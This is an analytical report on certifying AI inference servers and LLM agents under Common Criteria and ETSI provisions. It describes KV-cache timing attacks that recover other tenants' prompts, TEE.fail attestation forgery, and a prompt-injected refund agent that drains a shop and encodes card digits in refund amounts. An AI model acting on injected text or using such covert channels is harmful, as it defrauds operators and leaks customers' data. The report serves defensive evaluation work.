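All the provisions in the table that are hard to test are recommendations, perhaps because ETSI was being cautious. But some that a laboratory could easily test are also recommendations. A platform can meet every "shall" in the table, verify all its firmware at start-up and still run a swapped model without checking it. For the illustrative server, this is a larger gap than any of the vague provisions, and changing one "should" to "shall" would close it.

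Even some of the "shall" provisions may not be binding. ETSI put the quota, and the rule that only the tenant allocated a resource may use it, under "EXAMPLE" headings. Examples normally illustrate a requirement, so a vendor could argue that these provisions don't have to be met. The headings are probably a layout mistake, but an evaluator has to go by the text.

ETSI added the provision on injection in March 2026, two months before publication. It recommends isolating prompt, data and reasoning "to prevent injection attacks by malicious users", and a note suggests separate processes or separate hardware channels. A laboratory could check that the accountant's question and the invoice travel to the model separately. However, the model has to read both to answer, and that is when an injection can take effect. The wording also doesn't quite fit this case, because the accountant is an innocent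 user and the attack is in the invoice.

The provision also has no corresponding threat in ETSI's 2023 tables. Injection appears there once, next to buffer overflows, as a way of attacking an exposed interface to obtain data or take control of the machine. This is an older kind of software attack, and the tables don't cover a document that misleads a model. ETSI warned that the tables were not exhaustive, but a vendor who wanted to use this provision in a Security Target would have to write the missing threat first.

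The provision on outputs fails for a different reason. Suppose the clinic's model writes a letter that doesn't name a patient's disease but mentions a drug that doctors prescribe only for that disease. A pharmacist who reads the letter will know the disease, but most people won't. Whether somebody can infer sensitive data from an output depends on what that person already knows, and an evaluator cannot test for every reader. ETSI suggests running a second model beside the first to detect attacks, but that adds another learned component, which raises the same question.

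Elsewhere, ETSI calls the fifteen internal connections between the platform's components "not testable" and treats them as advisory. It makes no such remark about injection or outputs.

In its announcement, ETSI (2026) describes the document as a technical specification and a security baseline for platform designers. It isn't a Protection Profile, and a laboratory couldn't certify a product against it as it stands. A profile would need a boundary, assumptions about the environment, requirements in the catalogue's language and an account of the evidence evaluators must gather. NIAP's profile shows how much detail this involves. To test the single requirement that administrators replace factory passwords, the evaluator checks the vendor's description and the manual, resets the machine, confirms that it allows nothing except setting new credentials, sets them, and confirms that the old ones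 no longer work. Someone would have to write similar instructions for each of ETSI's provisions, and it isn't clear what those instructions would be for the last two in the table.

### The shared cache

The draft's requirement to clear memory before reuse appears inadequate because inference engines save time by reusing results from earlier requests. Many requests begin with the same text, such as a long set of standing instructions. The engine keeps the intermediate results for that text in the key-value cache and reuses them when another request starts the same way, so the first token of the reply arrives sooner. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) measured the difference with the engine vLLM, a small open model and a shared beginning of 2,119 tokens. The first token took 149.6 milliseconds without a cached copy and 32.8 milliseconds with one.

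If the engine shares the cache among tenants, any tenant can test guesses about how another's prompt began by timing its own requests. As *Mirage* (2026) explains, the attacker takes a beginning that is already known, appends a candidate word and measures how quickly the reply starts. A fast start means that the guess matches something in the cache, and the attacker then moves on to the next word.

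Researchers published several such attacks in 2024 and 2025. Addagada reports that one of them, PromptPeek, identified cached prompts in 99 to 100% of trials on the engine SGLang. Under realistic limits on the number and speed of requests, another attack, InputSnatch, recovered the disease from structured medical prompts in 62% of attempts and the description of symptoms in 13.5%. These rates aren't comparable, because PromptPeek picks the right prompt from a list of candidates while InputSnatch fills in a blank in a known form.

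The clearing requirement applies when one user gives up a piece of memory and another receives it, so it doesn't cover this case. The engine keeps the clinic's entry on purpose, and the accounting firm never reads it. The firm learns from timing only that the entry exists. An evaluator who searched reused memory for traces of the clinic's text would find none and would rightly pass the server.

*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024), which describes one of the early attacks, notes that ending all sharing would also end the savings. It therefore explores a compromise in which requests share entries only in groups of several tokens, so an attacker has to guess a whole group at once. vLLM uses groups of sixteen by default. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, a completely unknown group has about 10⁸³ possibilities.

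This protection is much weaker when prompts follow a template, as business prompts often do. If the accounting firm's software always asks for the transactions of a numbered account in a given month, the attacker knows everything except the number. Addagada calculates that an eight-digit account number leaves 10⁸ possibilities, whatever the size of the group. An attacker can check whether a particular account is in the cache with a single request. For the clinic, that could reveal that somebody is a patient there, which bears directly on ETSI's provision that a tenant should have difficulty inferring the existence of another.

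Addagada's remedy is to make the entries of different tenants impossible to match. The engine finds entries by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text. The hash of the first group depends on its tokens, and each later hash depends on the one before it:

h₀ = H(tokens₀), hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, tokensⱼ)

If the engine mixes a secret value for each tenant, a "salt", into the first hash, every later hash changes too:

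h₀ = H(salt, tokens₀)

The same text then has different fingerprints for the clinic and the accounting firm, so neither can hit the other's cache entries. vLLM already has a setting for the salt, but the value has to come from the gateway, because only the gateway can identify the authenticated tenant. The draft puts both the gateway and the engine inside the boundary, so the vendor has to ensure that the gateway passes the correct salt to the engine, and the laboratory can check that it does. If the gateway were outside, the Security Target would need another assumption, that the salt is correct.

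Salting from the first token also stops tenants from sharing the cache for harmless text, such as common standing instructions. Addagada proposes adding the salt only where the private part begins and estimates that this would keep about 93% of the time saved when 2,000 of the 2,119 tokens are common to all. He based the estimate on his timings without building the scheme, and he tested the defence as a whole only in simulation. Salting doesn't work for caches that match prompts by similarity of meaning, so the operator has to divide the index of such a cache by tenant.

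The catalogue has suitable language for the leak, though not under residual information. Common Criteria calls a flow that circumvents the policy an illicit information flow. The vendor can promise to limit its capacity, to prevent particular types of it, or to allow none. Limiting the capacity would be a mistake here, because even at one bit per second, or one yes-or-no answer per second, an attacker could check 86,400 account numbers a day. Promising that no illicit flow exists would oblige evaluators to look for every conceivable channel. The draft does better to name the type of flow and prevent it with an access rule that a request may reuse an entry only if the same tenant created it or the operator has marked the text as common.

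A laboratory could test that rule by repeatedly sending a document as the clinic, then the same document as the accounting firm, and comparing the delays. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) finds that the strength of the signal depends on the length of the shared text, model size, system load and hardware, so a test with a short document at one load could miss a leak that is plain under other conditions.

The leak could occur without anyone breaking a rule in the draft, and an evaluator would have found it only by thinking to look for it. The ROCA flaw was similar. A vendor working from ETSI's tables in 2023 would probably have written the clearing requirement, passed the test and shipped the leak. Researchers have since described the channel publicly, so any competent laboratory should now look for it.

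### How much is inside the boundary

All these claims depend on a large amount of software. ETSI divides the platform into hardware, a basic software layer (the operating system, accelerator libraries and virtualisation) and a layer above it with the machine-learning frameworks and management tools. The illustrative server has nearly all of this inside its boundary. Unlike a separation kernel, the inference engine has to accept requests from unknown users, schedule them, manage memory across several accelerators and run whatever model architecture the developer has chosen.

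A flaw in the engine would also be serious. The engine reads the weights and every tenant's prompts, so an attacker who ran code inside it could read them all, despite the access rules and the encrypted disk. Such an attacker would look for buffer overflows and failures to check input, which Janovsky and colleagues found to be the most common flaws in certified products. At EAL4 the evaluators would have to examine the source code, much of it written by people the vendor has never employed and who are still changing it. Version 0.26.0 of vLLM, for instance, no longer allows groups of a single token, so the same attack could give different results on two releases.

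The vendor could make the evaluation cheaper by moving the engine outside the boundary. NIAP's platform profile, revised in April 2026, sets roughly the same boundary. It covers the hardware and firmware of servers, including graphics processors, but excludes what it calls tenant software, meaning the operating system and everything that runs on it. A tenant here is the software itself, not a customer. Direct attacks by one tenant on another are out of scope, but the profile includes the threat that a tenant learns about others through physical side effects of the machine's operation. The profile requires exact conformance and can't be combined with other profiles or add-on modules, so a vendor can't use it as a base and add requirements for the engine.

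A server certified under this profile would have well-protected firmware, which matters because an intruder in the firmware could undermine everything above it. But the evaluation would address the draft's five threats only marginally. The weight file, the signature check, the cache and the log of who changed the model all depend on software that the evaluators would not have examined.

The ETSI and NIAP documents don't mention any inference server that holds a Common Criteria certificate. This is weak evidence that none exists, since neither body was trying to list products. A proper search would start with the CCRA's list of certified products and the sec-certs database. It would have to check the boundary in each Security Target because, as with Clavister's firewall, a vendor could truthfully advertise a certified server for AI even if the evaluation didn't cover the inference engine.

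## Confidential computing on AI accelerators and the assumption of physical security

The illustrative inference server relies on a locked room to protect the contents of its memory. This may well satisfy the hosting company, which owns the room. But the model's developer has to hand the weights to a business it doesn't control, and would prefer that nobody there, including the administrators, could read them.

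Chip makers offer confidential computing for this purpose. The processor and the accelerator protect data in a trusted execution environment while programs are using it. They also produce attestation, which is signed evidence of the firmware and software running there. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* treats the host operating system, the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) and even the cloud provider as untrusted. If the protection works, the vendor can change the draft's selection in the catalogue's template for stored-data confidentiality from persistent memory to "any memory".

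### From power-on to the first prompt

Suppose the hosting company installs a server with an Intel or AMD processor and eight GPUs from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, and the developer sends it an encrypted copy of the weights. Pieced together from NVIDIA and from Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, the start-up goes roughly like this:

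1. The GPUs start in confidential mode. Each one contains a private signing key that NVIDIA fused into the chip during manufacture and that no software, firmware or host system can read.
2. The processor creates a protected virtual machine and encrypts its memory with keys that the hypervisor never has. Intel calls this technology TDX, and AMD's version is SEV-SNP. The processor also measures the software loaded into the machine, which means that it computes a fingerprint of it.
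3. A program inside the virtual machine asks a key broker, which the developer runs elsewhere, for the key to the weights.
4. The program collects the evidence: the processor's signed measurement and a signed report from each GPU.
5. An attestation service checks the signatures and compares the measurements with reference values, a list of fingerprints of firmware and software known to be good.
6. If everything matches, the broker releases the key into the protected memory. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPUs over an encrypted link. Traffic between the GPUs is encrypted as well.
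7. The inference engine begins to accept prompts.

If an administrator at the hosting company replaces the engine with one that copies the weights to a disk, the measurement changes and the broker withholds the key. A laboratory could test this by altering one file in the software and then requesting the key.

How much a customer can learn from checking a node against reference values depends on who keeps those values. In November 2025 Google launched Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models in protected environments on its own accelerators. The Hacker News' *Google Launches 'Private AI Compute'* (2025) reports that the nodes validate each other against Google's internal reference values. This should keep a tampered node out of the system, but a customer who distrusts Google can't learn much from it because Google keeps the values private.

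On 9 November 2026, Google announced the TPU 8tx, a system for customers that combines an existing TPU, Google's own accelerator chip, with a fifth-generation AMD EPYC processor. According to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, AMD's technology checks each accelerator's identity and security configuration before giving it direct access to protected memory. AMD says that prompts and weights stay encrypted in the host's memory and in transit, and that hardware isolation protects them while the TPU runs.

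There is little to evaluate yet. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists the system as "Coming soon", TechRadar notes that key security details remain unpublished, and Google's documentation still states that customers can't attach TPUs to confidential virtual machines.

### What the protection costs

NVIDIA advertises performance of up to 98% of an unprotected system, a loss of as little as 2%. Its own measurements on a Blackwell Ultra server running a large Qwen model show throughput falling by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests.

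Asad and Grunseid measured the slowdown independently of NVIDIA, though they work for Confidential.ai and presumably want the technology to succeed. They ran the same models on the same server with eight B200 GPUs, with and without confidential computing. A well-configured system lost 1 to 3% of its throughput when serving a model and 10 to 13% when training one. Standard inference software lost 30 to 40%.

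The large losses came mainly from the processor's commands to the GPU, each of which took about 12 microseconds longer with encryption. In a simulated step of text generation with 181 separate commands, the protected system was 2.41 times slower. When the software submitted the commands together, it was only 1.04 times slower.

If a laboratory evaluates the standard engine, these losses give customers a strong reason to replace it with a patched one, which would take them outside the evaluated configuration. Confidential mode also makes testing awkward, because the GPU disables its fine-grained timers and profiling tools, which could leak protected data. Asad and Grunseid had to switch on a debug mode to trace individual commands. An evaluator who did the same would be examining the GPU in a state that no customer should use.

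Asad and Grunseid did not test whether the protection holds. They took the guarantee as given and measured its price.

### Which parts hold a certificate

The certificates that vendors do hold cover much less than the start-up described above.

| Product | Certificate | Level | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 GPU, the generation before Blackwell | FIPS 140-3, number 5446 | 2 | Around the end of July 2026 |
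| NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs | None found | – | – |
| NVIDIA Vera PSC Cryptographic Module | FIPS 140-3, still in review | – | In review since 16 September 2026 |
| Google TPU 8tx | None found | – | – |
| NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software 6.0.9.3.1 | Common Criteria | EAL4+ | 19 February 2026 |

FIPS 140-3 is a North American standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt, sign and hold keys. The source for the H100's certificate is *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, an announcement by Corsec, the consultancy that helped NVIDIA obtain it. The announcement is undated, but atsec's *Cryptographic Testing* dates certificate 5445 to 28 July 2026 and certificate 5461 to 5 August. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* shows that the GPU had been on the list of modules under test since February 2024, so validation took nearly two and a half years, and by then NVIDIA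 was selling a newer generation.

That newer generation may be somewhere in the process. NIST's *IUT List* (2026), the American standards institute's list of modules under test, includes no NVIDIA GPU or TPU as of 28 November. But it leaves out modules that have moved on to review, such as one from NVIDIA's Vera generation listed in sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* (2026). No certificate for Blackwell or the TPU 8tx was found under SESIP, a scheme for components of connected devices that is derived from the Common Criteria.

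NVIDIA has experience with the Common Criteria. The product described in sec-certs' *NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1* (2026) separates programs on computers in cars, much as the separation kernel does. A buyer who saw only "NVIDIA" and "EAL4+" might easily make the mistake of thinking that the company's data-centre GPUs have this certificate too.

### Fifteen minutes with the machine

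In 2025 two groups of researchers published three attacks in which somebody with physical access to a server defeats these protections by attaching a cheap device to its memory.

| Attack | Equipment and time | Protections affected | Vendors' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | A low-cost device | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with older DDR4 memory | Intel and AMD: out of scope. AMD plans no mitigation |
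| WireTap | Under $1,000, under 45 minutes | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000, about 15 minutes | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with current DDR5 memory, and through them NVIDIA's confidential computing | Intel and AMD: out of scope. AMD plans no mitigation |

SGX, Intel's older technology, protects part of a program, while TDX protects a whole virtual machine. The times come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an analysis by an engineer at Ritual, a blockchain company that depends on this hardware. Earlier researchers had estimated that suitable equipment would cost about $170,000. The price matters because evaluators grade attackers partly by the equipment they need.

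TEE.fail is the most important of the three for AI. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines with trusted status. An attacker with such a key can sign false evidence. The engineer at Ritual recounts that the researchers forged an Intel attestation with nonsensical measurements and that it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

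The evidence in step 4 comes from both the processor and the GPUs, and anyone who can forge the processor's part can make an unprotected machine look protected. The researchers used this to run AI workloads outside the protected environment while the attestation still passed, without needing to break the GPU.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) names fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors, and says the research does not change Intel's earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, its reply to the memory-aliasing research, give the same reason for planning no mitigation. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), the fix requires a change to the encryption engine inside the processor, so machines already in service will remain vulnerable even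 with software updates.

A vendor can still fix a flaw that falls outside its threat model. In December 2025, AMD released firmware updates for several EPYC generations to address a different physical attack, which could let an intruder run code on the chip's security processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* calls the updates "defense-in-depth" and repeats that the attack is outside the threat model.

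Researchers also found attacks in 2026 that need no physical access. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, which lets a malicious cloud host read and change protected memory on AMD's platforms and forge attestation reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software attack that extracts the secret at the root of attestation on an older EPYC generation. A certificate with AMD's exclusions would still be correct after TEE.fail, but Fabricked defeats AMD's claim to protect against a malicious host. A certificate covering that claim would have missed a flaw inside the boundary, as the chip certificates missed ROCA.

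### The operator who guards the room

Suppose a vendor submits the confidential server to a laboratory for evaluation. The Security Target lists the threat that an administrator reads the weights through the host's software, and the assumption that only trustworthy people have physical access to the machine. The evaluators try to read the protected memory from the hypervisor and fail. They then alter the software and confirm that the broker withholds the key, so the server receives its certificate.

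Some months later, a technician at the hosting company extracts an attestation key from the machine in fifteen minutes. He uses it to forge evidence for an ordinary server, the developer's broker releases the decryption key to that server, and the hosting company has a readable copy of the weights. The certificate is still valid, because the laboratory tested the threat in the Security Target and the technician broke an assumption that nobody had agreed to test.

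The small company in the first example could accept the assumption of a locked room because it owned both the firewall and the room. Here the developer needs protection because it distrusts the hosting company, which controls access to the room. Evaluators can reject an assumption as unrealistic, but they would struggle to reject this one because data centres do have guards, even though the guards work for the hosting company.

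A vendor's description may not make clear that confidential computing assumes physical security. NVIDIA's description of its architecture gives examples of risks the design doesn't cover, including flaws in applications and an operator who shuts the workload down, but physical attacks aren't among them. The design relies on processors whose makers do exclude such attacks. *PAL*M* (2026), a research design for attesting properties of generative models, assumes an attacker who controls the host machine but explicitly rules out attacks on the memory bus and the physical swapping of GPUs.

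The H100 received its certificate about nine months after researchers showed that NVIDIA's attestation could succeed for an unprotected workload. There is no reason to think the certificate is wrong, since it covers the GPU as a cryptographic module and the attack takes keys from the processor next to the GPU. But a developer would be wrong to treat the certificate as proof that a hosting company can't read the model's weights.

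Intel and AMD can defend their position partly because they published their threat models, which a buyer could have read before TEE.fail. Large data centres are also hard to enter. The engineer at Ritual lists armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical control at Google's. Somebody would have to get the equipment past them, install it on a running server and retrieve the data. Several colleagues would probably know, and any of them might report it. *TEE Anchor* likewise says that machines in tightly guarded locations are likely to resist such attacks better.

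Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google, goes further in remarks the engineer quotes. She calls removing the host from the trust boundary a bad threat model, and says the aim is to make "compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". On this view, confidential computing protects customers who broadly trust their cloud provider against hacked host software, a curious administrator or a court order. That protection is useful, but much weaker than that of an architecture in which the cloud provider is untrusted.

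Even the protection against compelled disclosure has limits. The engineer notes that the American government issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, which require the recipient to hand over records and forbid it to tell the customer. An operator under such an order controls the firmware updates and connections around the protected machine, so it can get at the data in ways that are harder to notice than attaching a device to the memory. He also suspects that the chip makers keep copies of the root keys, though he admits this is speculation.

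The argument that guarded buildings protect the hardware from physical attack is weaker when the hardware is in a customer's building. Google will let selected customers install the TPU 8tx in their own data centres. According to TechRadar, Mark Lohmeyer, who runs computing infrastructure at Google Cloud, claims that confidential computing lowers the risk of physical operators reaching sensitive data even in facilities run by others. It probably does, since a technician could otherwise read the data without special equipment. But AMD excludes attacks on the memory bus from its threat model, and TEE.fail worked on the same generation of EPYC processors as those in the TPU 8tx. If a model's owner puts its weights on such a machine, the customer is best placed to steal them because it has physical access. Google may have added physical protections, but until it publishes them, the owner has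 to rely on the customer's guards.

### An endorsement of the location

A genuine Intel processor produces the same kind of attestation in a guarded data centre as in a basement, and nothing in the attestation identifies the machine's owner. The engineer at Ritual says he can take the firmware Google publishes for its protected virtual machines, run it at home and get evidence that looks exactly like Google's.

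Intel has therefore published a mechanism called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. A key broker could then refuse any machine that lacks an approved operator's signature. *TEE Anchor* proposes a similar endorsement by an organisation. Intel's mechanism is optional, and according to the engineer, its tools have not shipped.

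In a Security Target, this would turn part of the assumption into a requirement. The vendor could claim that the broker releases keys only to endorsed processors, and a laboratory could test the claim by presenting an unendorsed one. The requirement would stop the technician from using his forged evidence on an unknown machine, provided that the endorsement is tied to an identity he can't also forge. The laboratory still couldn't check how well the operator guards its machines, and a dishonest operator would endorse its own machines. The endorsement identifies the company the developer is trusting, which is useful if the developer trusts some operators more than others, but a developer who trusts none of them has to keep the weights in its own building.

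### What the measurement leaves out

If nobody has stolen a key or compromised the processor, attestation shows that genuine hardware measured particular firmware and software at startup, and that the measurements match the reference values. It can also show which weights the server loaded if the measured software accepts only a file signed by the developer, as the draft server does.

Attestation covers only what the hardware measures. The engineer reports that on Google's cloud, the host supplies certain configuration tables to the protected machine at start-up, and Google publishes no signed reference values for them. The tables can contain code that the machine runs, so a customer can verify all the signed firmware and still miss harmful code in the tables. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, so an attacker who later exploits a flaw in the inference engine will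 not change the measurement the developer has already accepted.

The accounting firm can likewise test guesses about a neighbour's prompts on a fully attested server, because the shared cache is part of the verified engine. The model that told the accountant her supplier's bank details matched would also have passed every start-up check, because the developer signed its weights and the server loaded them unaltered. The GPUs calculated the reply correctly, and the model's measurement would have been the same whatever the reply.

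## Certifying the mediator and leaving the language model outside the security functionality

If the hardware and the signature on the weights can't show whether a reply is good, a vendor could leave the reply out of the certificate and certify what the model is allowed to do. Seth Nielson, who heads the American firm Crimson Vista, proposed this at the annual conference of Common Criteria users in Rome on 1 October 2026. According to the abstract of his talk, ICCC's *Strategies for CC Compliance for Systems with LLMs* (2026), a vendor can already get a product with a language model through an EAL2 evaluation. The vendor isolates the model, leaves it out of the security functionality (the parts of a product relied on to enforce its functional requirements), and puts a deterministic "mediator" in its path. Nielson also describes a slower route, in which new packages of functional requirements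 would define guardrails for the model's outputs. A search found no slides or paper, so the details of both routes are unknown.

Nielson's reason is that the Common Criteria are rooted in determinism, where a given input should always produce the same output, and a language model doesn't behave like that. This is a little overstated. Laboratories evaluate random number generators, which are unpredictable by design, and ICCC's programme for the same morning lists a talk on certifying them. Such evaluations are possible because someone can specify the statistical properties of a good generator's output. An operator can also remove most of the randomness from a language model by always picking the most likely token, but that wouldn't help an evaluator determine which replies are right. Nielson's strategy avoids that difficulty too, because an evaluator can test a mediator against its written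 rules.

Under this strategy, the model can be part of the target of evaluation, but the vendor does not assume that it behaves properly. The vendor could make that assumption if the model were placed in the operational environment instead.

### The reference monitor

The idea is more than fifty years old. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the work of a panel advising the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. (This is James P. Anderson, not the Ross Anderson of the PIN-entry case.) Existing defences kept outsiders away from the machine, but the panel assumed that the attacker was a legitimate user who could write and run any program.

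Its answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements for it:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is always invoked.
- It is small enough for somebody to analyse and test completely.

A Honeywell computer of the time failed all three. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but programs had to call the operating system for tasks such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran without that restriction. The operating system therefore had to count as part of the security mechanism. It contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into it.

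Like the separation kernel, the reference monitor suits a language model because it works without information about a program's purpose. A model that has just read a hostile document is much like the malicious user's program because it has legitimate access and might attempt anything. The panel proposed certifying the mechanism that limits the user's programs rather than the programs themselves.

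Anderson also listed what the concept leaves out, including user identification, physical security, protected communications and hardware that works properly. Similar items appear among the assumptions in the earlier examples.

### What the standard requires of the architecture

The reference monitor concept remains in the modern standard under another name. Joint Interpretation Library's *Security Architecture requirements (ADV_ARC) for smart cards, and similar devices* (2021), guidance for developers and evaluators, explains that version 2 of the Common Criteria had functional requirements for mediation and domain separation. Version 3 moved both into an assurance requirement called ADV_ARC, under which the vendor describes the product's security architecture. Evaluators mostly cannot observe the architecture's security properties directly through an interface, so the vendor has to explain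 how the design achieves them. Joint Interpretation Library's *Security Architecture requirements (ADV_ARC) Appendix 1* lists four such properties: self-protection, domain separation, non-bypassability and secure initialisation.

For a customer-support agent that can pay refunds, the correspondence looks like this:

| Requirement of 1972 | Today's counterpart | In the support agent |
|---|---|---|
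| Always invoked | Non-bypassability | Only the mediator holds the key to the payment system, and the model has no other connection |
| Tamper-proof | Self-protection, secure initialisation | The model can't change the rules or the mediator's memory, and the rules are in force before the first request |
| Tamper-proof | Domain separation | The model runs on its own machine or in its own virtual machine |
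| Small enough to analyse | None in ADV_ARC; a separate requirement on internal structure (ADV_INT) | The mediator consists of a few short rules |

The Joint Interpretation Library says that an untrusted program's use of resources in its own domain is outside the control of the security functionality, provided that the program can't use resources outside that domain. The guidance is for smart cards at EAL4 and above, but Nielson's strategy needs the same principle, under which the model may produce any text within its domain.

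The last row of the table is a problem at EAL2. That level includes ADV_ARC, but the standard's packages don't include ADV_INT until EAL5, and evaluators don't have to read source code until EAL4. A laboratory could therefore certify the mediator from design descriptions and tests alone, even though the mediator's main advantage is that someone could read all of its code. A vendor can add a source-code review to an EAL2 evaluation, which also requires more detailed design documents. The review seems worth the money for a program this small.

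EAL2 also considers only attackers with basic attack potential. If the model is the threat agent, its attack potential depends partly on its skill at finding flaws in the mediator, and the containment failures of 2026 suggest that "basic" is too low a rating for some models.

### What counts as security functionality

The design documents for an evaluation divide the product into subsystems and, as the German software company SYSGO explains, describe how far attackers can reach their interfaces. The standard classifies each subsystem within the security functionality by its relation to the functional requirements. In the support agent, the code that compares a refund with the limit is enforcing. The clock that gives this code the date would be supporting, since the rule fails if the clock is wrong. A module that counts requests for a monthly chart is non-interfering because it does nothing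 to meet any requirement.

The standard counts a "non-interfering" module as part of the security functionality because it could do damage, and the vendor has to show that it does none. The chart module is an example if it runs in the same process as the mediator, where a bug in it could overwrite the refund limit. This is the wrong class for the language model, because nobody can show by describing a model's behaviour that it does no damage. To keep the model outside the security functionality, the vendor has to show that it has no means of doing damage.

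Anderson's second requirement gives evaluators a test for whether a component is outside the security functionality. He wrote that any program that escapes the monitor's check becomes part of the security apparatus. A component is therefore outside if every functional requirement would still hold when the component did the worst that its connections allow.

Whether the language model is outside the security functionality depends on how the requirements are worded as well as on how the components are connected. If the Security Target limits each refund to 100 dollars, the model is outside, because the mediator checks the amount. If the Security Target requires that only customers with damaged goods receive refunds, and the model determines from the ticket whether the goods were damaged, then the model enforces that requirement and the laboratory has to evaluate it. A learned filter used as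 the mediator is also inside, because it enforces a requirement.

The evidence starts with a list of every channel out of the model's domain. The evaluators check that the model's machine holds no credentials and that its network connection leads only to the mediator. The argument is much shorter if the model and the mediator run on separate machines. If they share one, the evaluators must also examine the inference engine and the accelerator's driver, because a flaw in either could expose the mediator's memory.

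The evaluators can then replace the model with a test program, because a real model can't be relied on to produce the worst requests. The test program can send malformed requests, enormous ones, or thousands in a second, while the evaluators watch whether the mediator ever allows something that the rules forbid. Passing this test doesn't prove that the mediator is secure. Anderson warned that when a team of expert attackers fails to break into a system, its security is still unknown. The laboratory therefore needs the design argument as well as the tests.

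### A refund agent with a hundred-dollar limit

Suppose an online shop uses a model to answer support tickets. It may read tickets and refund up to 100 dollars without asking anybody. The vendor gives the mediator four rules:

1. Accept only requests to read a ticket or refund an order, and refuse everything else.
2. Allow the model to read only open tickets.
3. Allow a refund only on an existing order, and only for an amount from 0.01 to 100.00 dollars.
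4. Record each request and the decision on it before carrying anything out.

These rules fit the catalogue's templates for access control and audit. An evaluator can test them by requesting refunds of $100.00, $100.01 and -$5, then a refund for an order that doesn't exist, and can check each result against the correct one.

At 10 p.m., a fraudster who once bought something for $20 submits a ticket containing text that manipulates the model into repeatedly refunding him $100 for that order. The model issues one refund every ten seconds. By 8 the next morning, it has issued 3,600 refunds and the shop has lost $360,000.

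Every functional requirement was met. No refund exceeded 100 dollars, each was for an existing order, and the log is complete.

A sensible vendor would also have allowed only one refund per order, up to the price paid. The fraudster would then need many orders of his own. But if the shop numbers its orders in sequence, the model can go through the numbers and refund other customers' orders instead. The shop may still lose nearly as much, even though the fraudster gains little.

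So the vendor adds a total limit of 2,000 dollars a day. The catalogue also has a template for this, a maximum quota over a specified period. An evaluator should test what happens when two 100-dollar requests arrive at the same moment and only 100 dollars of the quota remain, since a poorly designed mediator might approve both.

The attack on that night now costs 4,000 dollars because it runs past midnight, when the quota resets. If the quota applies to any 24-hour period, the loss is still 2,000 dollars.

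A patient fraudster does better by staying within the quota. If honest refunds come to 900 dollars a day, 1,100 dollars of the quota remain, which is enough for eleven false refunds a day without blocking anyone. A shop that reviews its refunds only once a month would lose 33,000 dollars between reviews.

| Limits in force | Attack | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| $100 per refund | One night, ten hours | $360,000 |
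| The same, plus $2,000 per calendar day | One night, ten hours | $4,000 |
| The same, plus $2,000 in any 24 hours | One night, ten hours | $2,000 |
| The same, plus $2,000 in any 24 hours | Eleven false refunds a day for 30 days | $33,000 |

In general, the loss is at most the quota multiplied by the number of periods before somebody stops the attack. The laboratory can test the quota, but how soon somebody reads the log depends on the shop and would be an assumption in the Security Target. The quota also creates a small weakness, because a fraudster who uses it up in the morning prevents honest customers from getting refunds for the rest of the day.

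Permitted actions can also carry information. There are 10,000 possible amounts from 0.01 to 100.00 dollars, so the amount of a single refund can encode four digits. If a customer has typed a card number into an open ticket, a manipulated model could send all sixteen digits to the fraudster in four refunds, provided he has four orders of 100 dollars or more. The mediator can close this channel by refunding only the full price, but someone has to identify the channel first, as with the shared cache.

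### Separating the plan from the data

The four rules limit what the fraudster can do with the model, but they can't stop his ticket from taking control of it. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, addresses the takeover itself by splitting the work between two models. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a privileged model that sees only the trusted request and writes a plan, and a quarantined model that reads the untrusted material but has no access to tools. An interpreter between them runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks security policies before every tool call.

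In the shop, the trusted request might be to read each ticket and refund the order if the goods arrived damaged. The privileged model turns this into a short program that fetches the ticket, uses the quarantined model to extract the order number and check whether the customer reports damage, and issues one refund if so. The fraudster's text reaches only the quarantined model. It can make that model report damage, but it can't add a second refund to the program. To get 3,600 refunds, he would have to send 3,600 tickets, and he could falsely claim damage in each one without manipulating any model.

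Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested the design on systems in which one agent delegates work to others. (One of CaMeL's inventors, Ilia Shumailov, is among them.) They adapted AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the emails, web pages and files that an agent reads during ordinary tasks. They ran 949 attacked tasks for each of five models, with no protection, with CaMeL in each agent separately, and with an extended version called multi-CaMeL. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

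| Model | No protection | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
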